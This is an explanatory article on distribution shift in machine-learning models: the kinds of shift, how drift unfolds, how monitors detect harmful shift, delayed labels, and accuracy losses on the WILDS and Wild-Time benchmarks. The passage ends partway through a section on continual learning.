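# Distribution shift in deployed models: how accuracy falls and how the change is detected

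## What distribution shift is and why deployed models fail without warning

A machine-learning model is a function that an algorithm has fitted to examples. In supervised learning, the most common case, each example pairs an input, such as an email or a chest X-ray, with a label, such as "spam" or "pneumonia", and the fitted model predicts labels for new inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It has ordinary causes, such as a hospital replacing its scanners, spammers changing their wording, or an app spreading to a country whose users write differently. A domain is a group of data with a common source, such as one hospital, camera or year, and benchmarks such as WILDS measure how well a model performs on domains absent from its training data. The software keeps running whether a shift ruins the model's accuracy or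 leaves it unchanged, so its operators need monitoring that alerts them only to harmful shifts.

Statisticians treat data as samples from a probability distribution. A model's training data come from the training distribution, and the data it receives in use come from the deployment distribution. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) noted that textbook methods assume the two are identical. A test score can be relied on to predict accuracy in deployment only if that assumption holds. For example, a model that labels 95% of a test set correctly will also label about 95% of future inputs correctly if they are drawn independently from the same distribution as the test set.

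### Wrong answers with full confidence

Suppose a clinic trains a small model to flag fever. It takes a temperature x in degrees Celsius and returns the probability of fever as 1/(1 + exp(−4(x − 38))), which is 0.02 at 37 degrees and 0.98 at 39. Then the clinic buys thermometers that report Fahrenheit. A healthy patient's temperature now reads 98.6, and the model returns a probability that differs from 1 only after the hundredth decimal place. If one patient in twenty has a fever, accuracy falls to 5%, because the model flags everyone. The code still runs without error, since the input is still a number and the output is still a probability. The formula bases its confidence on how far a reading is from 38 and doesn't account for how far it is from the training data.

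Machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently", according to *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), whereas a compiler or a run-time exception catches many bugs in ordinary software. In the same way, a nurse would catch an obvious fault in a thermometer within the hour, but a thermometer that reads half a degree too high could go unnoticed for months.

Like the fever formula, large neural networks can make confident predictions on inputs far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. An input moved far enough from the origin in a fixed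 direction enters a region and never leaves it. In that region the class scores grow at constant but different rates, so the gap between them widens without limit and the leading class's probability approaches 1. The proof holds for almost every direction under a mild condition, but it requires inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, though Hein and colleagues cite many reports of confident predictions on strange images. They also proved that another design, the radial basis function network, spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes when the input is far from the training data, so overconfidence on distant inputs depends on the architecture.

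Milder shifts also cause problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested pretrained models for satellite imagery by discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence and measuring how much accuracy rose on the rest. On clean images, more confident predictions were more likely to be correct. As corruptions such as cloud and motion blur grew more severe, the gain in accuracy shrank to zero. For the most overconfident models it became negative, meaning the discarded predictions were more accurate than the ones kept. An operator who monitored only the models' confidence would have missed the shift.

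### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write P(x,y) for the joint distribution, the probability that input x occurs together with label y. It factors in two ways:

P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(x) is how common each input is, P(y) is how common each label is, and P(y|x) is how probable a label is given the input. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define the main kinds of shift by which distribution changes. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. In label shift, which they call prior probability shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y), how probable an input is given its label, stays the same. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes.

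*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates each kind of shift with a model that sorts property news into relevant and irrelevant articles for a reader looking for a flat. Covariate shift occurs when the news site hires a new editor and the writing style changes, but articles on homes remain relevant. Label shift occurs when a crisis brings more articles on homes and fewer on holiday lets, so the proportion of relevant articles rises. Concept shift occurs when the reader buys a flat and starts planning a holiday, which flips the correct label for each article even though the same articles keep arriving.

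The categories overlap. If flu becomes more common but produces the same coughs, P(x|y) stays the same but P(y|x) changes, because a cough is now stronger evidence of flu. Moreno-Torres and colleagues address this by defining each category by causal direction. Covariate shift applies to problems where the inputs determine the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift applies to problems where the label produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. Real changes often fit neither definition. For example, an epidemic changes how many people are ill, while mutations and vaccines change the symptoms.

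Monitoring the inputs alone can reveal a change in P(x), but not a pure concept shift, like the reader's new interest in holidays, because that kind of shift leaves P(x) unchanged.

Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) tabulates the different names, including "virtual drift" for covariate shift and "real concept drift" for concept shift. Many papers use "concept drift" for any change in P(x,y) over time.

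### How drift unfolds

Drift is distribution shift that unfolds over time in a running system. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a drift by its start and end points. In abrupt drift the two coincide, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that is calibrated differently. In gradual drift the old and new distributions coexist while the new one takes a growing share, as when a news reader whose interest is moving from property listings to holidays keeps going back to the listings. Some authors also distinguish incremental drift, in which the distribution passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. Recurring drift brings back an earlier distribution, and the usual example is holiday shopping.

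These patterns cause problems for different monitors. A monitor that compares this week with last week may detect an abrupt change immediately but never detect a slow one, because consecutive weeks differ little. When drift recurs, a model that an operator discards in January may be suitable again the following December.

### Harmful and benign shift

The risk of a model f is its expected loss, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where ℓ is the penalty for each prediction. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful when the risk in deployment exceeds the risk on the training distribution by more than a tolerance the user sets in advance. They call all other shifts benign, including those that lower the risk.

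Two examples illustrate benign shift. In the first, the inputs are points spread evenly over a square, and the label depends, apart from a little noise, on whether a point lies outside a quarter circle around one corner. In deployment, the points are concentrated near that corner. This is a clear covariate shift, but the arc has not moved, so a model that has learned it remains accurate. In the second, each of two classes forms a round cloud of points, and the clouds' centres lie four standard deviations apart. The share of class 1 drops from 70% to 30%, which is a large label shift, but the best boundary for the original mix misclassifies about 2% of cases before the change and 3% after it.

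In a later simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the clouds are closer, with their centres two standard deviations apart. If class 1 makes up 25% of the training data, the best boundary misclassifies about 13% of cases. The error rate doubles to 26% if class 1 grows to 75%, and falls to 9% if class 1 shrinks to 10%. If a rise of up to five percentage points in the error rate is acceptable, the shift becomes harmful once class 1 passes roughly 44%. Whether a shift does harm therefore depends on where the model makes its mistakes, as well as on the kind and size of the shift.

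Some people would not want an alarm in the case where errors double, because the model still misses about 33% of class 1 and mislabels about 6% of class 0, and only the mix of classes has changed. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, count alarms caused by prevalence alone as spurious and track the error rates within each class instead. The alarm is correct if shift is defined by risk, since users now receive twice as many wrong answers. The disagreement is mostly about what to do next. Moving the cut-off to suit the new proportions brings the error rate back to 13% without relearning the classes.

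### False alarms, power and delay

A monitor's false-alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when there is nothing it should flag. Its detection power is the probability that it raises an alarm when there is something to flag, and its detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm. What a monitor should flag depends on its purpose. If a shift is real but benign, an alarm is correct for a monitor that tests whether the inputs have changed, but it is a false alarm for one meant to detect harm.

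Collecting more labelled cases makes a rise in the error rate easier to detect, but it also delays detection. If a model has an error rate of 10%, chance alone routinely produces anything from 4 to 16 errors in 100 labelled cases, so a rise to 15% can go unnoticed. In 1,000 cases the usual range is about 81 to 119, so 150 errors would be well outside it, but the operator has to wait ten times as long.

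Testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on fresh data every day for a month, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their sequential test to keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, no matter how often the data are checked.

### Labels that arrive late or never

Counting a model's errors requires the correct answers, which may take a long time to arrive. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) calls the time between an input and its label verification latency, and treats it as infinite when the label never arrives. A bank may take weeks to confirm that a card payment was fraudulent. In software defect prediction, *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites discovery delays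 from one day to over eleven years, with medians typically near or below 90 days. Developers label a change as clean if no defect appears within a waiting period, so some of these labels are wrong.

A model's decisions can also leave some cases without labels. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and Prati and de Faria point out that accuracy computed only from accepted applicants can be biased.

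*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows that delayed labels can prevent a monitor from detecting a model's decline. The simulated detector was set to fire when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, dropped more than 5% below its baseline. It fired soon after the model began to degrade when labels were instant, but never fired during the simulation when labels were delayed by months to years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes. Monitors that watched only the inputs did no better, since their alerts were sporadic, appeared even before the drift, and bore no relation to its size.

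Monitoring the inputs is nevertheless common when labels are missing. But as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, detecting a shift does not show how the shift affects the model.

### Three research traditions

Research on distribution shift comes from communities that long used separate vocabularies. In data-stream mining, a program must process an endless sequence of data as it arrives. Gama and colleagues describe the basic loop as predicting, diagnosing the loss once the label arrives, and updating the model. Most detectors that track errors come from this field. Researchers who study dataset shift start with a fixed training set and a fixed test set, and examine how their distributions differ and what a learner can do about it. In continual learning, a model trains on a succession of tasks with changing data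 and little access to the earlier data. *LibContinual* (2025) identifies the central difficulty as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when the model trains on new data. Deployed models can face the same problem because a shift alarm often leads to retraining.

### The parts of a monitor

Almost every monitor combines reference data, a statistic and a threshold. The reference data represent normal conditions and may be a labelled sample set aside at training time or records from a period when the system worked well. The statistic reduces recent data to a number, such as an error rate, the average of an input or the distance from the reference data. The threshold sets how far that number can move before the monitor raises an alarm. Some detectors add a lower warning threshold, at which they start storing recent examples in case the model has to be retrained.

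*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) sets out a general scheme in which the program responds to an alarm by immediately retraining the model on recent labelled data. That would be a poor choice for the clinic with the Fahrenheit thermometers, where a line of code that converts the units would be enough. After other alarms, the right response is to return to an earlier model or limit what the system may do.

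*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources. It finds that detection is largely automated, but people still do much of the work of configuring monitors, investigating alarms and responding to them. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and 9 evaluated monitoring in live production.

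## The WILDS benchmark and how much accuracy models lose

Early research on distribution shift used datasets for practical tasks, such as classifying land cover or judging whether a text is positive or negative, but these were mostly small by later standards. By the late 2010s, many researchers were instead creating shifts themselves by recolouring handwritten digits, adding noise to photographs, or training a model on cartoons and testing it on photos. These shifts are easy to control, but a model that copes with them can still fail on real ones. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give two examples in *WILDS*. Some image models withstand added noise but lose accuracy when the dataset changes, and one training method helps on a standard image benchmark but consistently hurts on satellite images. They built the WILDS benchmark to measure how much accuracy ordinary models lose under shifts that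 occur in practice. The version published in 2021 has ten datasets, most of them adapted from collections that specialists had assembled for their own work, such as tumour slides and photos from wildlife cameras.

To enter the benchmark, a dataset had to meet three criteria. Standard models had to perform much worse under the shift than without it. The split into training and test data had to match a real use, which Koh and colleagues worked out with specialists in the field. The dataset also needed "potential leverage", meaning training data from several domains, with each example's domain recorded. For example, a learning algorithm can get some evidence that stain colour is irrelevant from the slides of three hospitals that stain tissue differently, but not from the slides of one hospital.

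### Training and test data as mixtures of domains

Koh and colleagues give each domain d its own fixed distribution P_d over inputs and labels. The training and test distributions mix these domains in different proportions:

P_train = Σ_d q_train(d) P_d

P_test = Σ_d q_test(d) P_d

The weight q(d) is the share of the data that comes from domain d, and it can be zero.

In domain generalization, none of the test domains appears in the training data, as when a model trained on data from some hospitals is used in another. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in the training data, but the proportions change. For example, a filter for toxic comments may be trained on few comments that mention Muslims and then used where such comments are common.

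A model's risk on a mixture of domains is the average of its risks on the separate domains, weighted by each domain's share of the mixture, R_test(f) = Σ_d q_test(d) R_d(f). Suppose a comment filter is right on 95% of comments from one group and 65% from another. If the first group supplies 90% of the comments, overall accuracy is 92%. If the shares swap, overall accuracy falls to 68%, even though accuracy on each group is unchanged. No mix of the two groups can bring it below 65%. Accuracy on the worst domain is therefore a lower bound under subpopulation shift, and Koh and colleagues usually report that figure. Domain generalization has no such bound, because developers have no labelled data from the new domains, and the usual measure is average performance on those domains.

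Five of the ten datasets involve only domain generalization, one involves only subpopulation shift, and four combine the two. In FMoW, a collection of satellite images, the test images come from later years than the training images, but both cover the same five regions of the world.

The domains in the mixture can differ in several ways. Each wildlife camera has its own background and its own mix of animals, so both P(x) and P(y) change with a new camera. In PovertyMap, which estimates wealth from satellite images, the relation between input and label can change too. Metal roofs indicate richer households in Kenya and Uganda but may indicate poorer ones elsewhere. Because each P_d is fixed, a hospital that replaces its scanner has to count as a new domain. The benchmark excludes feedback, in which a model alters the data it later receives, as when fraudsters adapt to a fraud detector.

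### The ten datasets and their scores

The scores below date from 2021 and come from models that Koh and colleagues trained by empirical risk minimisation, the ordinary method of minimising the average loss over the training data. Higher scores are better on every measure.

| Dataset | Input | Label | Domain | Metric | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | photo from a wildlife camera | animal species | camera | macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
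| Camelyon17 | patch of a lymph-node slide | tumour or no tumour | hospital | accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | microscope image of cells | one of 1,139 genetic treatments | batch of experiments | accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | molecule, as a graph | results of 128 biochemical tests | molecular scaffold | average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | overhead photo of a wheat field | boxes around the wheat heads | place, time and sensor | detection accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
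| CivilComments | online comment | toxic or not | demographic group mentioned | accuracy on the worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | satellite image | building type or land use | year and region | accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | satellite image | wealth in household assets | country, urban or rural | correlation, lower of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | product review | one to five stars | reviewer | accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
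| Py150 | Python code | next token | code repository | accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The in-distribution scores for CivilComments and Amazon are plain averages over all comments and all reviews. The F1 score for a species combines precision with recall, which is the share of the species' photos that the model finds. Macro F1 averages these scores over species, so rare and common species count equally. Average precision is high when a model ranks molecules that are active in a test above inactive ones.

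These figures are out of date. The networks used, such as ResNet-50 for images and DistilBERT for text, are small by current standards, and Koh and colleagues deliberately kept the training simple. People who know how a particular dataset was made can also do far better than the baseline. In a 2019 public competition that used the same RxRx1 test batches, the leading entrants came close to perfect accuracy, against 29.9% in the table. They used larger networks and more complete images, combined predictions from two images of each sample, trained on some labelled samples from the test batches, and exploited the fixed layout of the experiments.

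### Separating the shift from harder test data

A model may score lower on new data because the data have shifted or because the new cases are harder for any model. Both apply to GlobalWheat, whose training photos come from Europe and whose official test photos come from North America and Australia. Wheat grows more densely in some places, and crowded wheat heads are harder to tell apart, so even a model trained on photos from those places might do worse there.

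In the most common comparison, which Koh and colleagues call train-to-train, a model trained on the old domains is tested on fresh data from the same domains. This needs no extra labels, but it compares scores on two different test sets. The cleanest comparison is test-to-test, in which a second model is trained on the new domains and both models are tested on the same data. That requires about as much labelled data from the new domains as from the old, and none of the ten datasets has enough. As a compromise, Koh and colleagues use mixed-to-test, in which they move some of the new data into the training set, remove the same amount of old data where they can, and test on the remaining new data.

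Write A(S,T) for the accuracy of a model trained on S and tested on T. The apparent drop then splits into two parts:

A(old,old) − A(old,new) = [A(old,old) − A(mixed,new)] + [A(mixed,new) − A(old,new)]

The first bracket is roughly the difference in difficulty, and the second is roughly the effect of the shift. Four of the datasets have all the figures needed for the calculation.

| Dataset | A(old,old) | A(mixed,new) | A(old,new) | Difficulty | Shift |
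|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat | 77.1 | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| FMoW, worst region | 58.3 | 48.6 | 32.3 | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 82.9 | 71.0 | 10.3 | 11.9 |
| RxRx1 | 35.9 | 39.8 | 29.9 | −3.9 | 9.9 |

For GlobalWheat, an operator who compared only the first and third columns would attribute a loss of 27.5 points to the shift, twice its measured effect. For RxRx1, the same comparison understates the effect, because the new batches contain more of the cell type that the model handles best and are therefore slightly easier.

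The split is approximate. The model trained on the mixture has to handle both old and new domains, and its training data includes only a limited amount from the new one, so a model trained entirely on the new domain could score higher than the second column. If so, the shift did more harm than the last column indicates. This matters most for Camelyon17, where Koh and colleagues added only one slide from the new hospital to keep the other nine for testing.

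WILDS uses the simple comparison for iWildCam and Py150. The 323 cameras in iWildCam and the 8,421 code repositories in Py150 were divided almost entirely at random, so neither side of the split should be harder on average. For OGB-MolPCBA, WILDS compares a split by molecular scaffold with a random split of the same molecules. In CivilComments and Amazon, some of the gap may exist because some examples are harder to classify. People may disagree more often about whether a comment is toxic when it mentions certain groups, and some reviewers may write text that gives little hint of their star rating.

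### How much the metric matters

In iWildCam, macro F1 falls by 16 points on photos from new cameras, but accuracy falls by only 4, from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the photos contain no animal, and a few common species fill many of the rest, so a model can get worse at recognizing rare animals without losing much accuracy. This shift may be benign for someone who wants to discard empty photos, but an ecologist counting an endangered species would call it harmful, so whoever sets a monitor's tolerance has to choose the loss function first.

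An average can also hide a large loss in one region. On FMoW, average accuracy falls from 59.7% on images from before 2013 to 53.0% on images from 2016 onwards. Accuracy falls by about 3 points in Asia and Europe, 6 in the Americas and 11 in Oceania, but in Africa it falls from 69.1% to 32.3%. Africa was one of the two regions with the highest accuracy before the shift, so checking regional accuracy at launch would have given no warning. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more over the period, and that it has a different mix of buildings, with far more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. A shortage of training images does not explain the drop, because Oceania had even fewer.

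The largest gap in the benchmark, 36.2 points for CivilComments, is between two scores on the same test set, so it does not reflect a change in the data. Koh and colleagues divide the comments that mention any of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic, which gives sixteen overlapping groups, and report the accuracy on the worst one. Toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam are among the hardest to classify, with 57.4% accuracy, and make up 0.4% of the test set. Users would see the worst-group accuracy if every incoming comment belonged to that group. The gap is a good reason to worry about unfair treatment, but it does not predict how far a deployed filter's accuracy will fall.

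Chance accounts for part of the gap between average and 10th-percentile accuracy on the Amazon reviews. Each reviewer in the test set has only 75 reviews, so some would have low accuracy by chance even if the model were equally good for everyone. Koh and colleagues calculate that chance alone would put the reviewer at the 10th percentile at 65.4%, compared with an average of 71.9%. The actual figure is 53.8%, so the model's accuracy does differ between reviewers. Moving to unseen reviewers has a much smaller effect, lowering average accuracy from 74.7% to 71.9%. A monitor that tracks many small groups will have the same problem, because chance partly determines which group has the lowest accuracy in any week.

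### Differences between hospitals and between training runs

Camelyon17 is the dataset closest to a medical deployment, and later researchers have often used it to test detectors of harmful shift. Its slides come from five Dutch hospitals: three supply the training data, a fourth is used for validation, and the fifth is the official test. Accuracy is 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth because its slides looked the most unusual, and they stopped training when accuracy at the fourth was highest, which inflates that score. Even so, a loss of 23 points is clearly larger than normal for a move to a new hospital.

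The result also depends on the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Koh and colleagues trained the model ten times, changing only the seed. Accuracy at the fifth hospital varied with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, and they could not tell from the other hospitals' data which runs would do well there. Choosing settings by accuracy at the training hospitals raised accuracy at those hospitals to 98.7% but lowered it at the fifth to 65.8%.

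Differences in staining are the main source of the shift, and earlier work on the same slides closed the gap by varying the colours of the training images. Koh and colleagues left that technique out of their baseline because they wanted to test general methods. In the mixed-to-test comparison, adding one slide from the fifth hospital to the training data raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. A hospital may therefore recover much of the loss by having a pathologist annotate a single slide.

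### The shifts that WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues also examined datasets with real shifts that did not qualify for WILDS. One records pedestrian stops by the New York police under the stop-and-frisk policy. They oppose the policy, which they describe as racially discriminatory, and used the records to study how such data behave. The task is to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one, based on what an officer could observe before the stop. They trained the model on stops from 2009 and 2010, tested it on stops from the next two years, and set the threshold so that it found 60% of all weapons. Among the people it flagged, 36.2% of White pedestrians had a weapon, compared with 18.3% of Hispanic and 13.5% of Black pedestrians.

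Poor representation in the training set does not appear to explain the gaps between groups, since more than 90% of the stops were of Black or Hispanic people. When Koh and colleagues trained a model only on stops of Black pedestrians, its precision for them was 13.1%, no better than before. Training only on stops in the Bronx, the borough with the lowest precision, changed precision there from 7.5% to 7.4%. They conclude that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. A gap between groups therefore does not prove distribution shift, and retraining on the affected group may not narrow it.

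Other shifts reduced accuracy little or not at all. A model that recognised cars, pedestrians and traffic signs in photos from New York was right 87.9% of the time there and 86.9% in California. Another, trained on a mix of day and night photos, scored 87.1% on the same mix and 89.7% on photos taken outside daytime. The second comparison does not control for difficulty, and earlier work on the same photos found that models are worse at drawing boxes around objects at night. Recognising that a car is present may be an easy task, since tail lights are enough.

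Models lost little accuracy on later product and restaurant reviews. A model trained on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 was at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate in any of the next five years than a model trained on reviews from those years. On Yelp, the largest gap was 3.1 points. The effect of a change in product category varied by category. A model trained on reviews of books, films, household goods and electronics reached 75.2% accuracy on clothing reviews, compared with 83.0% for a model trained on clothing reviews, but for most categories the difference was modest or absent.

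Koh and colleagues also excluded a dataset because they could not tell how much of the loss in performance came from the shift. The task was to predict where two proteins, MAX and JUND, bind to DNA in new types of cell. For JUND, average precision fell from 54.1 on familiar cell types to 42.9 on new ones. However, models trained on one cell type at a time reached 62.4, which suggests that a single model could not fit all the cell types even without a shift. Training was also unstable.

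Koh and colleagues selected datasets for their large drops in accuracy, so WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often shifts do harm or how much accuracy a typical deployed model loses. Adding the rejected datasets would not solve this, because they are not a random sample of real deployments either. They do, however, provide realistic examples of harmless shift, and developing a monitor requires these as much as examples of harmful shift. For example, a test that compared the brightness of driving photos would raise an alarm every evening, even though the model still identified objects as accurately as before.

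### Training methods that use domain labels

WILDS records each example's domain to help algorithms learn more robust models. Koh and colleagues tested three algorithms that use these records. CORAL adds a penalty to the average loss when the means and covariances of the network's last-layer features differ between domains, which pushes the network to represent all domains, such as hospitals, alike. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) penalises features for which the best linear classifier differs between domains. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises max_d R_d(f), the risk on the training domain where the model does worst, instead of the average risk.

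Ordinary training usually matched or beat methods designed for distribution shift, such as CORAL and IRM. CORAL raised macro F1 on iWildCam from 31.0 to 32.8, the only improvement outside CivilComments. IRM lowered it to 15.1, and lowered accuracy on RxRx1 from 29.9% to 8.2%. When Koh and colleagues tuned the strength of the CORAL and IRM penalties, they chose the weakest setting on most datasets. On the molecule dataset, the penalties kept the networks from fitting even the training data. Average precision on that data was 20.0 with CORAL and 15.9 with IRM, compared with 36.1 for ordinary training.

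On CivilComments, Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. Toxic comments are a minority in the dataset, and the simpler method of training on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. It also lowered average accuracy by about two points.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaos Is a LADDER* that the correct prediction rule may itself differ between domains, as with the metal roofs. A search for what all domains have in common might then fail, because no single rule would suit them all. Their method trains a separate classifier for each training domain. For a new domain, it summarises the visual style of a set of unlabelled images and measures the distance d_e from that summary to the style of each training domain e. It then combines the classifiers of the nearest domains, weighting each in proportion to exp(−d_e/τ),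 where a larger τ spreads the weight more evenly.

Jiang and colleagues report higher overall and group-averaged accuracy on FMoW and on a version of iWildCam that they regrouped by location, so their iWildCam scores are not comparable with the official ones. The method assumes that places that look alike have similar relationships between image features and labels. If two countries look the same from above but metal roofs indicate different things in each, the method will pick the wrong classifier, and unlabelled images will not reveal the mistake.

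### Scores since 2021

Labels are often scarce where a model is deployed, but unlabelled data are plentiful. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), known as WILDS 2.0, added unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets and kept the labelled data and the metrics unchanged. It reported limited success for methods that make features look alike across domains, methods that train a model on its own predictions for the unlabelled examples, and methods that first learn general features without labels.

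Larger pretrained models brought more progress. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a vast collection of captioned images, can classify a photo without further training by choosing the closest match among phrases such as "a photo of a zebra". Its accuracy holds up well under many shifts in everyday photos. On the specialised images in WILDS, however, its accuracy without further training is notably low, according to *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025), so developers need to train it further on the task, or fine-tune it.

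Fine-tuning can undo some of the robustness that made CLIP attractive. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) broke CLIP's internal representations into features such as "ladder" or "red paint" and found that only 19% remained in use after fine-tuning. WiSE-FT, an established remedy that averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, kept 43%. Morelli and colleagues instead penalise the model during fine-tuning for activating features that the original CLIP did not use for the same image. Fine-tuning can still change how much weight the model gives to "ladder" in a photo of a fire engine, but the penalty discourages new shortcuts. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, and its shifted variants, this method matched or beat the best earlier ones. Morelli and colleagues note that a simpler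 penalty on any change in the representation recovers most of the robustness.

Some later papers use the WILDS images without following the benchmark's evaluation rules. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports ordinary accuracy for iWildCam and FMoW instead of macro F1 and worst-region accuracy, respectively. It also describes the FMoW test set as images from 17 countries absent from the training data, whereas the official split divides the images by year and includes every region in both training and test data. Scores like these cannot be compared with the official ones, given how far the two iWildCam metrics diverged in 2021.

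*Proposal2Adapter* (November 2026) follows the official splits and metrics for both datasets. With a medium-sized version of CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning reaches a macro F1 of 35.2 on iWildCam, about four points above the 2021 ResNet-50. The paper's own method, a form of test-time adaptation, takes a few unlabelled images from the new camera and derives a small adjustment to the model's weights from each. It combines these adjustments before classifying the remaining images. This raises the score to 39.2, the highest among the methods the paper compares that use the same version of CLIP. The best earlier method in that group, from *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, had beaten its own predecessor by 5.1 points, but its score of 35.2 only matches ordinary fine-tuning.

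On FMoW, *Proposal2Adapter* reaches 46.5% accuracy in the worst region and 59.0% overall, up from the 2021 figures of 32.3% and 53.0%. The gap between worst-region and overall accuracy has shrunk from about 21 points to about 12. Another method, DA-MergeLoRA, scores higher than *Proposal2Adapter* in the worst region but lower overall.

It is harder to tell whether the newer models are less affected by the shifts or just better at the tasks. Across many models, accuracy with a shift tends to rise with accuracy without one, which is why Koh and colleagues ask developers to report both. The iWildCam score of 39.2 is still below the 47.0 that a ResNet-50 achieved in 2021 at cameras from its training data, and a fine-tuned CLIP would probably score even higher at those cameras.

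## How models lose accuracy over months and years

A model's training data ages even if the model stays in the hospital that supplied it. Most WILDS datasets concern changes of place, person or instrument. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark for shifts over time alone, with five datasets and six tasks. Four tasks are to predict gender from American yearbook photos, land use from satellite images, the news section from a HuffPost headline, and the subject of a preprint from its title. The other two use diagnosis and treatment codes from a Boston hospital to predict whether a patient will die there and whether a patient will return within 15 days. Each dataset had to change naturally and gradually, and performance on it had to drop substantially.

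The scores below come from models given ordinary training. Each score is the percentage of correct predictions, except for hospital deaths, where it is the AUC, the percentage chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. An AUC of 50 is no better than guessing. The last column gives scores for models trained on data from all years, including the test years.

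| Task | Training years | Test years | Score in training years | Score in test years | Score in test years, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photos | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Readmission | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Hospital deaths | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
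| News headlines | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Preprint titles | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

These scores fall by 11.5 points on average, or about 15% of their starting values, compared with the 20% average drop reported in the abstract of *Wild-Time*. Even the 15% figure is on the high side, because Yao and colleagues tried cut-off dates that put between 40% and 80% of the data before the split and, for each task, kept the date with the largest drop.

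The last column helps show whether the later examples are simply harder. In five tasks, a model that had seen data from the later years recovered most of the loss, so outdated training data was probably the main cause. In the readmission task, the model that had seen later data scored four points lower than the one trained only on the past. The loss in that task may have another cause, such as later patients being harder to predict.

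Accuracy on yearbook photos fell unevenly over time. It dropped to 63.1% in the worst year, but models did better on photos from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

Yao and colleagues also ran a streaming evaluation, which resembles the routine of a company that updates its model every year. If R_ij is the score in year j of a model trained up to year i, the streaming score averages R_ij over all training years i and the K years after each:

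Avg_stream = (1/(|T|K)) Σ_i Σ_{j=i+1}^{i+K} R_ij

Here |T| is the number of training years. K is ten years for yearbook photos and three for headlines. Most conclusions were the same as with a single cut-off date.

### Continual learning and invariance against ordinary training

*Wild-Time* compares ordinary training, which ignores dates, with twelve other methods. Continual-learning methods train on one period after another. The simplest of these, fine-tuning, continues training from the previous period's weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for earlier data.

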